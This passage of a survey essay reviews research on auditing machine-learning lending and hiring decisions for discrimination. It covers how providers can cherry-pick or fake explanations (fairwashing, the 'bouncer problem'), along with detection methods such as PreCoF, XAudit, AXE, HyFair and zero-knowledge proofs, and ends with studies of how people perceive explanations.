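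A feature is not legitimate just because it is useful for prediction. Grabowicz (2022) warns in *Fair and explainable machine learning under current legal frameworks* that the business-necessity defence leaves a loophole, because training algorithms are good at finding accurate proxies.

Courts differ on when using a proxy counts as direct discrimination. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) explains that it can under EU law if the proxy is "inextricably linked" to a protected trait. UK courts require everyone whom the criterion disadvantages to have the trait, which resembles Sonna and Grastien's definition. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a swimming pool gave free entry to people of pensionable age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. This disadvantaged only men aged 60 to 64, so it was direct sex discrimination. The CJEU takes a broader approach and has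 held that a ban on large, conspicuous signs of belief at work may be direct religious discrimination, although some people wear such signs for political reasons.

A perfect match in the data may not be enough for a court either. Weerts and colleagues examined a dataset from the 1994 US census in which 19,715 men and one woman had the entry "husband", which they think is almost certainly inextricably linked to sex. All 23 people from Laos in the same data were in one racial category, but Weerts and colleagues doubt a court would accept country of origin as a proxy for race. The sample is small, and the CJEU has held that country of birth doesn't by itself establish a person's ethnic origin.

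Lenders often have to set their own threshold for calling a feature a proxy. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes flagging a feature if some range of its values is at least a chosen number of times as common inside a protected group as outside it. In Californian census data, lacking a high-school diploma was about 3.2 times as common among people recorded as "some other race" as among everyone else. Education is therefore a proxy at the threshold of 3 used in that experiment, but not at the 19 used in tests on artificial data. Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, leaves the number to each organisation and notes that lenders already accept credit scores, even though these differ between groups.

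An auditor should ask the provider which features it protects, which constraints it assumes and what threshold it uses, then repeat the tests with other reasonable choices. If the verdict changes, the provider and the auditor disagree about what the law or fairness requires, and a more detailed explanation of the model won't resolve that.

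## Explanations selected by the party being checked

Most of the checks described so far rely on the provider to answer honestly. A bank that fears a discrimination claim has a reason not to, and it usually controls the model, the software that explains it and the choice of explanation. It can mislead an applicant without telling her anything false, because several counterfactuals are often true of the same refusal and it only has to send one. It can also send her a false explanation.

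### Cherry-picking

In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) imagine a lender, Bob, who refuses Alice a loan. Bob tells her she would have got it with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She gets a raise, applies again two years later and gets the loan, so the explanation was good advice. But she would also have got the loan the first time if she had been a man. Bob had said he preferred explanations that change fewer features, so by his own standard he should have given her that explanation, which changes one feature instead of two.

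Their definition of cherry-picking depends on a standard like Bob's. A provider's procedure consists of one or more models, one or more methods for generating explanations, and a score for ranking the results, with a rule for breaking ties. For each applicant, this produces a ranked list of candidate explanations. The provider cherry-picks if it reports any candidate except the first. The definition assumes that the ranking is sound and does not cover whether it is fair.

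In the main example, a bank refuses a 30-year-old woman who has a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The software finds five altered versions of her profile that the bank would have accepted.

| | Income | Sex | Job | Age | Features changed | Rank by features changed | Distance | Rank by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | €25,000 | Woman | Temporary | 30 | – | – | – | – |
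| A | €28,000 | Man | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1 | 1.044 | 2 |
| B | €30,000 | Woman | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 2 | 1.500 | 4 |
| C | €26,000 | Woman | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 3 | 1.025 | 1 |
| D | €35,000 | Man | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 4 | 1.470 | 3 |
| E | €30,000 | Man | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 5 | 1.803 | 5 |

If the bank ranks candidates by the number of features changed, it has to send A, which reveals that her sex mattered. Sending C instead would be cherry-picking. But the bank can look at the candidates first and then announce that it ranks them by distance. To calculate the distance, it rescales income and age to run from 0 to 1 across the six rows, counts a change of sex or job as 1, and takes the straight-line distance. C then comes first by 0.019.

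Both rankings are reasonable, and ranking by distance even has an advantage here, since counting features leaves B, C and D tied. An auditor who checks the bank's arithmetic will find no mistake. The only problem is that the bank chose its ranking after seeing the results, and the table doesn't show when it chose. Hinns and colleagues call withholding part of the real procedure in this way "omittance".

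### What an auditor with the code can check

Hinns and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With full access, the auditor gets everything the provider says it used, including the model, the code, the ranking and the random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices so that anyone can repeat a run exactly). With partial access, the auditor lacks some of this, such as the seeds or the model. At the lowest level, the auditor sees only the explanations.

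The full-access test used a random forest and Adult, a standard dataset of US census records. A program called DiCE generated the explanations. The version used copies values from other people's records into the person's own, starting with one feature and trying more until the decision changes. Running it with ten random seeds gave ten candidate explanations for each person. The imaginary provider secretly avoided candidates that changed sex, relationship or marital status.

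When this provider claimed to rank by distance, an auditor who reran the first ten cases found that some explanations were not the closest available. The auditor found no discrepancy in those ten cases when the provider claimed to rank by the number of features changed, because an explanation that avoided the three features always tied for the fewest changes. In the first 100 cases, eight explanations changed more features than necessary. An auditor who drew ten of those 100 cases at random would have had about a 42% chance of missing all eight. If 8% of a large set of explanations break the stated rule, an auditor needs to check about 36 to have a 95% chance of finding one.

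Even a perfect match proves only that the stated procedure could have produced the explanations. A provider might have tried 50 seeds and disclosed only the ten whose explanations never mentioned sex.

With partial access, an auditor might look for explanations that seem worse than they should be. Hinns and colleagues tested this approach by running DiCE with 50 different seeds for the model and 50 for the search. They ran it twice for each seed, once with every feature open to change and once with the sensitive features locked, which made 100 pairs of runs. Each run explained the same 500 decisions. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the run with locked features changed fewer features on average than the run with every feature open.

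Locking features can shorten DiCE's explanations because DiCE doesn't look for the best possible one, which a restriction couldn't improve. Having fewer options can lead it to a better first success. A provider that conceals the role of sex can therefore report shorter explanations than an honest one. Locking the features still made the explanations no shorter in 75 of the pairs, so it tends to leave some evidence. But an auditor has no unrestricted run to compare against, because a real provider supplies only one run.

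### Why the explanations alone are not enough

Hinns and colleagues conclude that cherry-picking is undetectable when the auditor has only the explanations and knows nothing about the model or the method. Any explanation could have come from some model and method, so any explanation might have been on the provider's list. Without knowing anything about the provider's procedure, the auditor can neither prove cherry-picking, which requires finding a candidate that the procedure generates and that ranks higher than the reported one, nor clear the provider, which requires ruling out every such candidate.

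The auditor can sometimes detect more if the provider has committed itself to a simple type of model. Suppose a bank says that it uses a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It tells a woman earning €40,000 that she would have got a loan if she earned more than €50,000, and a man earning €60,000 that he would have got one if he earned €50,000 or less. In a linear model, extra income either helps everyone or hurts everyone, so the two explanations can't both come from the model the bank described. Hinns and colleagues note that many banks use simple models by custom, but the law does not require them to. The check also catches only false descriptions of the model, so a bank that really uses a linear model can still choose which true counterfactual to send.

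### Questions the provider has to answer

An applicant may do better by asking for more explanations than by trying to prove that the provider selected the first one. Asher and colleagues model this as a game between an applicant who can't see the model and a bank that would rather not help her. She wins once she has every counterfactual in the "fair and adequate" set, which together resolve what puzzled her and expose any prejudicial factor. How long this takes depends on what she is allowed to ask.

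If an applicant may only ask for "another" explanation, the bank can keep replying with changes that have nothing to do with her problem until it runs out of them. In the worst case, the number of replies grows exponentially with the number of features. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 1,350 possible changes even if the bank only considers those that involve three or fewer features. At one letter a week, sending them all would take about 26 years.

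If the toy bank's applicant may name the change she wants tested, she can ask at once what would have happened if she were a man. Anna would need to think of testing a certificate and a change of sex together. Asher and colleagues show that finding the whole set of explanations by naming changes is "PLS-complete". PLS is a class of problems that can be solved by making small improvements until none is possible. Each step is quick, but there may be a huge number of them, and no known method avoids this in every case. A PLS-complete problem is as hard as any in the class.

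The applicant's best option is to challenge the bank by claiming that certain facts about her should have been enough for the loan, which the bank then has to correct or complete. If she claims that an income of €50,000 should be enough, the bank can't just deny it, because that income is enough for some people. It has to add the missing condition that the applicant must be a man. With challenges, the time she needs grows only in proportion to the number of counterfactuals in the set.

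This result depends on the bank's duty to answer helpfully and truthfully. It also doesn't count the bank's work in finding the answer, which could be considerable for a large model. Still, it is a good argument for giving applicants a right to challenge as well as a right to be told something. Even *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* may not give EU applicants a right to name the change.

### The bouncer problem

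The duty to answer is worth little if the bank can lie. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a provider to a club bouncer who turns people away because of the colour of their skin. Because this is illegal, he invents a reason they are likely to accept, such as their shoes.

A provider can systematically hide discrimination by making the discriminatory decision, finding a second model that ignores protected features but gives the same answer for the person affected, and then explaining the second model. For example, the toy bank might say that it refuses everyone with an income of €50,000. The applicant can confirm that her income is €50,000 and that the bank refused her, but she cannot check whether it would refuse a man with the same income.

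Le Merrer and Trédan prove that no single explanation can expose this trick, because there is always a second model that ignores protected features and gives the same decision. One such model refuses this applicant and accepts everyone else. Many less contrived models would also work, since for a yes-or-no decision, exactly half of all possible models that ignore protected features refuse her.

The bank's original remark about €100,000 was true, so no evidence could refute it. The claim that the bank refuses everyone on €50,000 is false, and one man on €50,000 with a loan would refute it. Le Merrer and Trédan call a pair like Clara and Hugo, who differ only in protected features but get different decisions, an "incoherent pair", and every biased classifier has at least one.

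To see how hard these pairs are to find, they trained 30 small neural networks on German credit data and treated four features as protected: employment, sex and marital status (a single feature in the data), age, and being a foreigner. They took 50 people, gave each of them the protected features of each of the others, and counted how often the decision changed. Replacing all four features changed 4.25% of decisions, while replacing only sex and marital status changed 0.27%. At these rates, a user would need to test about 106 pairs for a 99% chance of finding an incoherent one by changing all four features, and about 1,700 by changing only sex and marital status. (The paper gives higher figures, 160 and 2,555, which correspond to a 99.9% chance.)

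Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that an isolated user could hardly detect the lie. This seems right, especially as a provider can limit how many queries it accepts, but an auditor with proper access could easily do 1,700 reruns. The rates are also low partly because these particular networks relied little on the four features. Le Merrer and Trédan themselves suggest that stronger discrimination is easier to expose.

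### Fairwashing and how to detect it

Fairwashing means passing off an unfair model as fair by manipulating its explanations. *Fairwashing* (2019) presented software, LaundryML, that searches for simple sets of rules that copy a model's decisions closely but look fairer than the model does. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that such rules can also rationalise unfair decisions about people outside the group the provider built them to explain, so an auditor who tests the rules on new cases may still find that they fit. Aïvodji and colleagues propose measuring the risk by finding how much unfairness varies among the simple models that copy the real one closely, since a wider range gives a provider more freedom to choose one that looks fair.

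Hinns and colleagues describe another test, which compares how accurately the simple model copies the real one for different groups. At the toy bank, the rule "refuse everyone on €50,000" correctly predicts the bank's decision for every woman with that income but for none of the men. A gap like this is suspicious, but it doesn't prove fairwashing, since any imperfect copy will fit some groups better than others. Hinns and colleagues say fairwashing can't be eliminated completely.

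Providers can also fairwash LIME and SHAP scores. These methods test the model on artificial files, many of which do not resemble any real person's. A provider can therefore build a model that discriminates on realistic files but uses a harmless feature to decide the others, and the scores will then make that feature look important.

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for this, called AXE, which uses only real files. It takes the features that an explanation ranks as most important and finds the people most like the applicant on those features alone. It then checks whether the model's decisions about those people predict its decision about her, and repeats this for everyone in the data. If the explanation names the features the decisions depend on, the predictions should be accurate.

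AXE scored the true explanation above the false ones in all ten settings tested, which used data on credit and criminal justice and models built to fool LIME or SHAP. In one credit example, the true explanation scored 1.00 and the false one 0.68. Two older measures, based on how far the output moves when features are artificially altered, did worse. One failed in three of the ten settings and the other in seven.

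This was an easy case for AXE, because the models decided by the protected feature alone and each explanation named a single important feature. At the toy bank, where sex and income matter equally, AXE could not distinguish the explanation "sex" from the explanation "income". If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the bank refuses half of all women and half of all people on €50,000, so the two features predict its decisions equally well. A near-perfect proxy would score almost as well as the protected feature. Rawal and colleagues wrote the competing explanations by hand and tested one known type of manipulation, so a provider that knew about AXE might find another type that it misses.

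Auditors who can't run the model at all have an even harder task. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines what such auditors can learn from a sample of decisions and their explanations. Many local explanations, including LIME's, amount to a simple rule that should match the model for people similar to the applicant. To check the rule, the auditor needs the decisions about several people it covers. The smaller the share of people a rule covers, the larger the sample must be, and with many features that share is often tiny. If each of 20 unrelated features has to fall within a range that covers half the population, only about one person in a million qualifies. The paper concludes that such auditors need more access to the model.

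### Fixing the procedure in advance

Hinns and colleagues recommend restricting the provider's choices beforehand rather than trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards. The provider should disclose its full procedure, including every setting and seed, and report how much computation it allowed in steps rather than minutes, because a faster computer searches further in the same time. Where the search is random, a policy should determine the seeds, or the provider should combine the results from several seeds. They also want regulators to agree on standard rankings and methods for sectors such as banking.

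A standard ranking would stop the bank from switching to ranking by distance after seeing candidate A. But if the standard ranked by distance, the bank could follow it and send C, and the applicant would still not learn that her sex mattered. An auditor looking for discrimination therefore needs more than a good general ranking. The standard should also require the provider to answer, for each protected feature, a request for a minimal change that includes it, because that answer does not depend on the ranking.

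### The right to query the model

An auditor who is allowed to run the model on invented cases can look for incoherent pairs directly, without having to trust an explanation. Explanations may still save time. *XAudit* (2022) found that they greatly reduced the average number of queries an audit needed, although the worst cases still needed many. It left incorrect explanations to future work.

The provider may answer the auditor's queries with a different model from the one it uses for customers. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) prove that an auditor can't detect this from the official interface alone, no matter how many queries it allows. They propose comparing the interface's answers with data from a source the provider doesn't control, such as what ordinary users see. The concern is realistic,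 as they report that during the 2024 European elections researchers found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official interface for auditors and its public one.

The two sources rarely match perfectly even if the provider is honest. In an experiment on the Adult data, the auditor had to infer people's gender from their names and was right 94.2% of the time. An honest provider would therefore produce about seven mismatches in 127 comparisons, and the auditor should accuse it only if there are clearly more. With 127 comparisons in a total budget of 750 queries, the auditor detected manipulation 70% of the time. The method fails if the provider can influence the estimate of how many mismatches to expect, because it can then pass off its manipulation as ordinary error.

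A provider may also change its model after the audit. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much unfairness it could add without contradicting any answer that it gave the auditor. The gap between the two groups' approval rates can always grow by at least

(N − B) / s

where N is the number of people whose decisions the company would reverse to widen the gap as far as possible, B is the number whose decisions the auditor checked, and s is the size of the larger group.

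Suppose the data cover 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the audited model approves 600 of the men and 500 of the women. To widen the gap in approval rates as far as possible, the company would approve the other 400 men and refuse the 500 approved women, so N is 900. If the auditor checks 300 people, the gap can still grow from 10 percentage points to 70, even if the auditor chooses those 300 perfectly.

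The formula assumes that the company can use any model, including one that memorises the audited cases. In experiments with ordinary models, the gap still grew, but less than the formula predicts. The auditor may gain an advantage from information the company lacks. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) formalises auditing with prior knowledge, and Verma and colleagues report that such knowledge can limit manipulation only if it is private.

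### Cryptographic proof

Cryptography can prevent a provider from swapping models while letting it keep its model secret. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which the provider first publishes a *commitment*, a code calculated from the model's weights. The code doesn't reveal the weights, but a provider that later uses different ones will fail the check. With each decision, the provider sends a LIME explanation and a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets the applicant verify that the committed model and the stated method produced the explanation, without revealing anything else about the model.

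LIME's variations on the applicant's file are random, so a dishonest provider could keep trying different seeds until it got a convenient result. To prevent this, the system also has the provider commit to one random number in advance and the applicant send another. The two numbers together determine the variations, so neither side can choose them alone.

For standard LIME on small neural networks, producing a proof took up to about 90 seconds, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. The networks had two layers of 16 units each, and the data had at most 23 features, so these times are weak evidence about large models. Yadav and colleagues point out that their system can't stop a provider from training a model to discriminate while producing innocent-looking explanations. The proof would then correctly certify a misleading explanation. They suggest that proofs about how the provider trained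 the model could help.

Even an honest LIME explanation proves nothing about bias, so an auditor needs other evidence more than a certified explanation. But part of each proof already shows what the committed model decides for the invented variations on the applicant's file. The same technique could presumably prove what the model decides when only her sex is changed, which would settle whether her refusal was a biased decision without revealing the model. No law seems to require such a proof yet, and Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that current regulation does not support zero-knowledge proofs.

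## Pooling explanations from many decisions

An applicant normally sees one explanation, but a regulator, trade union or consumer group can collect thousands. Suppose 1,000 customers of the toy bank pool their refusal letters. Every letter mentions an income of €100,000 and none mentions sex, so the customers learn no more from all the letters than from one. They can learn more by noticing that they are all women. If a man with an income of €50,000 shows them his approval, they can prove that their refusals were biased decisions.

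Here the auditor recovers the missing information from the decisions, not the explanations, and this is likely to happen whenever a provider chooses what to disclose. Pooling makes explanations more useful if the auditor chooses the questions and asks the same ones about everyone.

### Counting explanations by group

In *PreCoF*, Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023) look for *explicit bias* by applying the direct test, which changes only the protected feature, to everyone who got the unfavourable decision. They then count how many decisions the change reverses in each group. The 25% figure for foreigners in Catalonia came from this count.

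Counting across people partly makes up for the direct test's failure in cases like Anna's. Suppose her employer also rejected a woman with a certificate and an employment gap. Changing that woman's sex would reverse the decision, and Anna could use this result as evidence of a rule against women with gaps, even if her own explanation doesn't mention such a rule.

*Implicit bias* is their term for possible indirect discrimination. PreCoF looks for it in a model trained without the protected feature:

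1. Take everyone who got the unfavourable decision and sort them by group. The auditor needs to know each person's group even though the model doesn't.
2. For each person, change one feature at a time. Try values spread across the whole range for a number, and up to ten common values for a category.
3. Record which features can reverse the decision by themselves.
4. For each feature, subtract the share of decisions it reverses in the unprotected group from the share it reverses in the protected group.

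Goethals and colleagues illustrate this with five boys and five girls from two schools. A model predicts that a student will fail if they went to the second school or have a low IQ. It predicts that four girls and three boys will fail, although more girls than boys actually passed.

| Feature changed | Failed girls who would pass | Failed boys who would pass | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| School | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 | +67 points |
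| IQ | 0 of 4 | 1 of 3 | −33 points |
| Hobby | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

The table correctly shows that the girls' disadvantage comes from the school. Hobby scores zero because the model doesn't use it, even though no boy in the example shares a hobby with a girl. One boy appears in none of the counts because he went to the second school and also has a low IQ, and no single change is enough to change the decision about him.

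Goethals and colleagues then trained random forests on five real datasets. The last column of the next table gives the gap between the two groups' rates of favourable predictions, in percentage points. The three figures are for a model with the protected feature, one without it, and one that also lacks the feature PreCoF ranked highest.

| Favourable prediction | Reversed by changing only the protected feature | Highest-ranked feature | Gap |
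|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 13 women, 1 man | Marital status | 17.0, 17.1, 16.8 |
| Young offender will not reoffend | 7 foreigners, 0 locals | National group | 17.5, 11.9, 1.0 |
| Community is not violent | None | Share of children whose parents never married | 4.5, 3.5, 3.5 |
| Above-average school grade | 3 boys, 0 girls | School | 4.3, 11.5, 6.6 |
| Law student will pass the bar exam | 45 non-white, 3 white | Admission test score | 15.9, 14.3, 7.5 |

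In the school data, the direct test showed bias only against boys, while the choice of school put girls at a disadvantage. Deleting sex from the model removed the part that helped girls and almost tripled the gap. In the income data, deleting marital status made little difference, probably because other entries such as "husband" carry much of the same information. Goethals and colleagues want courts and policymakers to decide whether using the top feature is justified, rather than always deleting it. They argue elsewhere that independent auditors should run the checks.

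PreCoF tries every feature, so a provider can't influence the result by choosing a distance measure or by stopping at a convenient explanation. The 25% rate is based on only 28 foreigners in the test data who had an unfavourable prediction, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 43%. This uncertainty doesn't change the fact that seven of those 28 decisions were biased.

People close to the cut-off also have more single changes that would alter their decision. In data on the risk that American defendants will reoffend, every feature appeared more often in the explanations for people who were not African-American, because they were nearer to a favourable prediction. A reader could easily mistake this for bias against that group. Another tool, CERTIFAI, instead compares the average size of the change each group needs. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) lists several later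 tools that use counterfactuals to audit fairness.

Auditors can pool SHAP scores in a similar way by comparing each feature's average score in the two groups, but the results can differ from PreCoF's. Goethals and colleagues planted a proxy for sex in a bank's customer data and trained a small decision tree on it. The proxy changed the tree's scores for people but never moved anyone across the cut-off of 0.5. It ranked first in the SHAP comparison but did not appear in PreCoF's results. When they raised the cut-off to 0.7 or 0.8, it ranked first in PreCoF too. PreCoF is the better guide to the decisions people received, but an auditor should also look at the effects on scores if the provider may later move the cut-off.

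### How many queries an audit needs

An auditor who can run the model can look for incoherent pairs without any explanations. If 1% of random pairs that differ only in sex get different decisions, testing about 300 pairs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one such pair. *XAudit* calculates how far explanations can reduce the number of tests needed when the auditor chooses the queries, knows the type of model and gets truthful answers.

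For a linear model, one counterfactual can be enough to show whether the model uses sex. The shortest path to the cut-off changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so the closest counterfactual changes sex if and only if the model uses it. Suppose a bank scores applicants by their income in units of €10,000, adds 0.5 for men, and approves scores of at least 6. A woman who earns €55,000 scores 5.5. If the bank codes women as 0 and men as 1, her closest counterfactual has an income of €59,000 and a sex of 0.2.

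Sex cannot take the value 0.2 in a real person, and practical software would normally allow only 0 or 1. The closest counterfactual is then an income of €60,000 with her sex unchanged, so the auditor learns nothing about whether the model uses sex. The result for linear models therefore depends on letting the search return people who could not exist, and a tool designed to give advice would avoid doing so.

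For a decision tree, the explanation can be the path of tests that led to the decision. If sex isn't on the path, the auditor changes a feature that is, so that the next query explores another branch. In the worst case this takes about as many queries as the tree has nodes, but the averages were much lower. A tree trained on census data had 188 nodes, and the auditor needed 11 queries, compared with 248 for random testing. A credit tree with 1,030 nodes took 54 queries instead of 905. (A tree can test sex and then give the same answer on both branches, so the auditor should confirm the finding with a matched pair.)

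*XAudit* also considers *anchors*, which are ranges of feature values within which the model always or nearly always makes the same decision. In the worst case they hardly help, but in an experiment on census data, ordinary anchors more than halved the number of queries needed to learn a linear model to the same accuracy.

These savings disappear if the auditor has to check the explanations. Under *XAudit*'s formula, an auditor would need about 18,000 samples to check, to within one percentage point and with 95% confidence, how often a single anchor holds. Random testing needs only about 300 pairs to detect a model that responds to sex in 1% of cases, so an auditor who suspects that the explanations are false would do better to ignore them and test pairs.

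Customers who pool their letters can't choose the queries, so they face the sampling problem that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg identified. They need about twice as many decisions to check their explanations if the narrowest one covers half as many people. In one of the paper's examples, a linear explanation for certain people must either be wrong about at least a sixth of the cases it covers or cover a share of at most 3^(1−d), where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that share is less than one person in a billion. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that such explanations are trustworthy, even if a campaign organisation coordinates them, but they think anchors can be checked when a model uses only a few features.

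Even true counterfactuals may reveal little about the rest of the model. Günther and colleagues proved in 2025 that they are not informative, in the sense defined earlier, if the model could be any differentiable function, because its output could change abruptly next to the applicant. They become informative if the output has a known maximum rate of change, which a provider could disclose. If the software guarantees the closest counterfactual, everyone closer to the applicant than that counterfactual gets the same decision as the applicant. Without that guarantee, each counterfactual adds just one more known decision, so 1,000 letters reveal the model's decisions for 2,000 profiles, though two of those profiles may form a matched pair.

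### Testing every decision twice

An auditor who can run the model can apply the direct test to everyone. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) presents a tool that queries a hiring system twice for each applicant. Someone first divides the features into legitimate qualifications and protected features with their close proxies. The tool then submits the real file, followed by a copy in which the protected features and listed proxies have the values of an advantaged group. It flags the decision if the outcome changes.

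Each flag is sound because it comes with an altered file that got the other decision. The absence of a flag proves much less. The tool wouldn't flag Anna, and it misses any proxy that nobody listed. Because it tries only one set of replacement values, it can also miss a decision that another combination would reverse.

Barach tested the tool on a model trained on the Adult data to stand in for a hiring system, with sex, race and being 40 or over as protected features. The tool flagged 8.0% of 14,653 decisions. Only 0.9% of all decisions, or about 130 people, were rejections that would have become acceptances with the replacement values. The other people flagged were accepted but would have been rejected with those values, so the values were not the most favourable for everybody.

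Barach reports that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest change in score finds 55% of the wrongly rejected people, whereas choosing whom to review by group finds 6%. These figures understate the tool's usefulness, because the two queries already identify every rejection that the replacement values would reverse. A reviewer who read only those rejections would find all of the wrongly rejected people in 0.9% of the files.

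Correcting every flagged decision raised the women's acceptance rate from 8% to 45% of the men's, still well below the 80% that the US "four-fifths" rule uses as its threshold for adverse impact. Barach attributes the remaining gap to features on the legitimate list, such as education and working hours, which correlate with the protected ones.

### Searching for clusters of discriminatory treatment

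Per-decision audits cover only people who applied, and they compare only two files at a time. In *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) search all possible profiles for the ones a neural network scores most erratically. They hold a profile's unprotected features fixed, try the possible combinations of protected features, and sort the scores into bands five percentage points wide. The number of bands that contain a score measures how much the protected features matter for that profile.

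Their software, HyFair, works in three stages:

1. It describes two copies of the network as a set of equations and inequalities. Both copies get the same unprotected facts but may get different protected ones. A solver looks for the largest possible difference between their scores. If it can prove that this never exceeds five points, the network passes.
2. Otherwise, the software starts from the pair that the solver found and makes partly random changes to the profile, looking for one whose scores fall into as many bands as possible.
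3. It samples 5,000 similar profiles and trains a decision tree to separate the 5% with the most bands from the others. It keeps a path through the tree as an explanation only if profiles that break the path's conditions have clearly fewer bands.

For one network trained on census data, the search found profiles whose scores fell into as many as 19 of the 20 bands. The same job, education and working hours could lead to almost any score, depending on the person's protected features. Only about 4 of the 2,245 discriminatory profiles were this extreme. One path in the explanation describes people who are not married to a civilian spouse, work roughly 40 to 64 hours a week, and have capital gains of at most $11,000. It also includes conditions on their type of employer and native country. An auditor could use such a description to decide which real files to check first. After Akash and colleagues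 used the explanations and test cases to correct the network, the number of discriminatory profiles fell to about 770.

A small number of bands might not affect any decision, because all the scores could fall on the same side of the cut-off. The clean results also need checking. Akash and colleagues treat two of their 20 networks as certified fair, but an older tool, Fairify, found discriminatory pairs in both. The networks were small, with at most 318 neurons.

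### Comparing explanations with outcome statistics

An outcome statistic such as the refusal rate for each group requires no explanations or access to the model. Three banks show what it can detect. The first is the toy bank, with its four kinds of applicant equally common. The second, from the discussion of the law, refuses everyone who earns less than €60,000, here 70% of women and 40% of men. The third accepts men with high incomes and women with low debts. Among its applicants of each sex, half have high incomes, half have low debts, and income and debt are unrelated.

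| Bank | Women refused | Men refused | Refused women who would be accepted as men | Refused men who would be accepted as women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy bank | 50% | 0% | 100% | – |
| Same income rule for everyone | 70% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Different rules for men and women | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Refusal rates reveal a problem at the first two banks but don't show how the banks differ. Changing the sex recorded in the files distinguishes the two, but that test alone would find no problem at the second bank, despite its unequal refusal rates.

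The third bank would pass any test that compares refusal rates, yet half of its refusals are biased decisions. An auditor who looked only at the difference between the last two columns would also miss this, because the biased decisions affect equal shares of both groups. Counting the other features reveals that the bank applies one rule to women and another to men. Lower debts would reverse every woman's refusal but no man's, and a higher income would reverse every man's refusal but no woman's.

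Some outcome statistics adjust for legitimate differences, for instance by comparing men and women who applied to the same department. The result depends on which differences the auditor adjusts for. In the example of the ten students, one such method attributes the whole gap between boys and girls to their hobbies, which the model never used. PreCoF avoids this error because it counts a feature only if changing it can reverse a decision.

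The reasons for two people's decisions can also differ when both get what they wanted. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) gives the example of two loan applicants who differ only in their protected group. The bank approves both, but the model penalises one more for debt and rewards the other more for income. If the applicants' complete reasons differ, at least one must include the protected feature, so the classifier is biased by Darwiche and Hirth's second test. A difference in SHAP scores is weaker evidence of bias, for the reasons given earlier.

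Researchers have begun to check for such differences directly. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) matches credit applicants from different groups on merit and compares their explanations. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) penalises a model during training if its explanations change with the reference group. An auditor checking a model trained this way should use a different kind of explanation, because the training has already pushed the kind used in training to look equal.

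Popoola and Sheppard argue that explanations produced after training can never certify that a model reasons the same way about every group. This seems right for methods such as LIME and SHAP, which only sample the model's behaviour. Outcome statistics can't certify it either. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) found that an auditor can estimate group fairness accurately while several models still fit all the answers the auditor has collected, and those models may reach the same decisions for different reasons.

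## What people conclude from the explanations they are shown

An auditor who understands what a sufficient reason implies can use a single one to prove that a classifier is biased. Most people who receive explanations have never heard of sufficient reasons, so they may miss evidence of discrimination in an explanation, or feel reassured by an explanation that contains no such evidence. Only experiments can show how often this happens.

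An experiment that tests whether people can detect biased decisions has to include unbiased ones too. Someone who calls every decision unfair will flag all the biased ones without being able to tell the two kinds apart, so the experiment should measure how much more often people object to biased decisions than to unbiased ones. Many experiments instead measure whether people consider a decision fair or trust the system. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl, in *On Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, note that earlier research mostly measured such perceptions and rarely examined whether people then made fairer decisions.

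### Early work on perceived justice

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, compared four styles of explanation using invented decisions about loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts. In one case, an insurer's computer refuses its cheapest rate to Sarah, a 35-year-old driver. The table gives examples of the four styles for a case like hers.

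| Style | What the driver learns | What she does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Input influence | How strongly each factor, such as age or night-time driving, counted for or against her | What would have changed the decision |
| Sensitivity | She would have qualified by driving 700 miles a month or less, or by doing 10% or less of her driving at night | Whether changing several facts together would have worked |
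| Case-based | A similar customer, Claire, had an accident the following year | Which facts about Claire mattered |
| Demographic | 29% of female drivers qualified, and 31% of drivers in their thirties | How many men qualified, and how the system decides |

All four explanations are partial. The influence list omits gender, while the demographic explanation gives a figure for women but none for men. Nobody could say whether gender affected the price, because there was no model behind the decision. The study therefore shows how people react to explanations, but it can't show whether they detect discrimination.

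In the laboratory, 19 people each talked through their reactions to 15 cases. One objected to a system that implied "your gender determines how you act". Another understood why an insurer would refuse a young man its cheapest rate, since young men have more accidents.

Binns and colleagues then ran two online experiments. In the first, 325 people each saw 12 cases, either with one style of explanation throughout or with none. The style generally made no significant difference to how just they found the decisions. In the two exceptions, it accounted for only about 3% and 6% of the variation in ratings, by our calculation from the reported test statistics. In the second experiment, 65 people saw four lenders or insurers explain the same refusal in four different styles. Here style had a significant effect on most ratings, accounting for about 4% to 8% of the variation, and case-based explanations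 did worst. People seem to notice what an explanation lacks when they can compare it with another, which an applicant with a single refusal letter cannot do.

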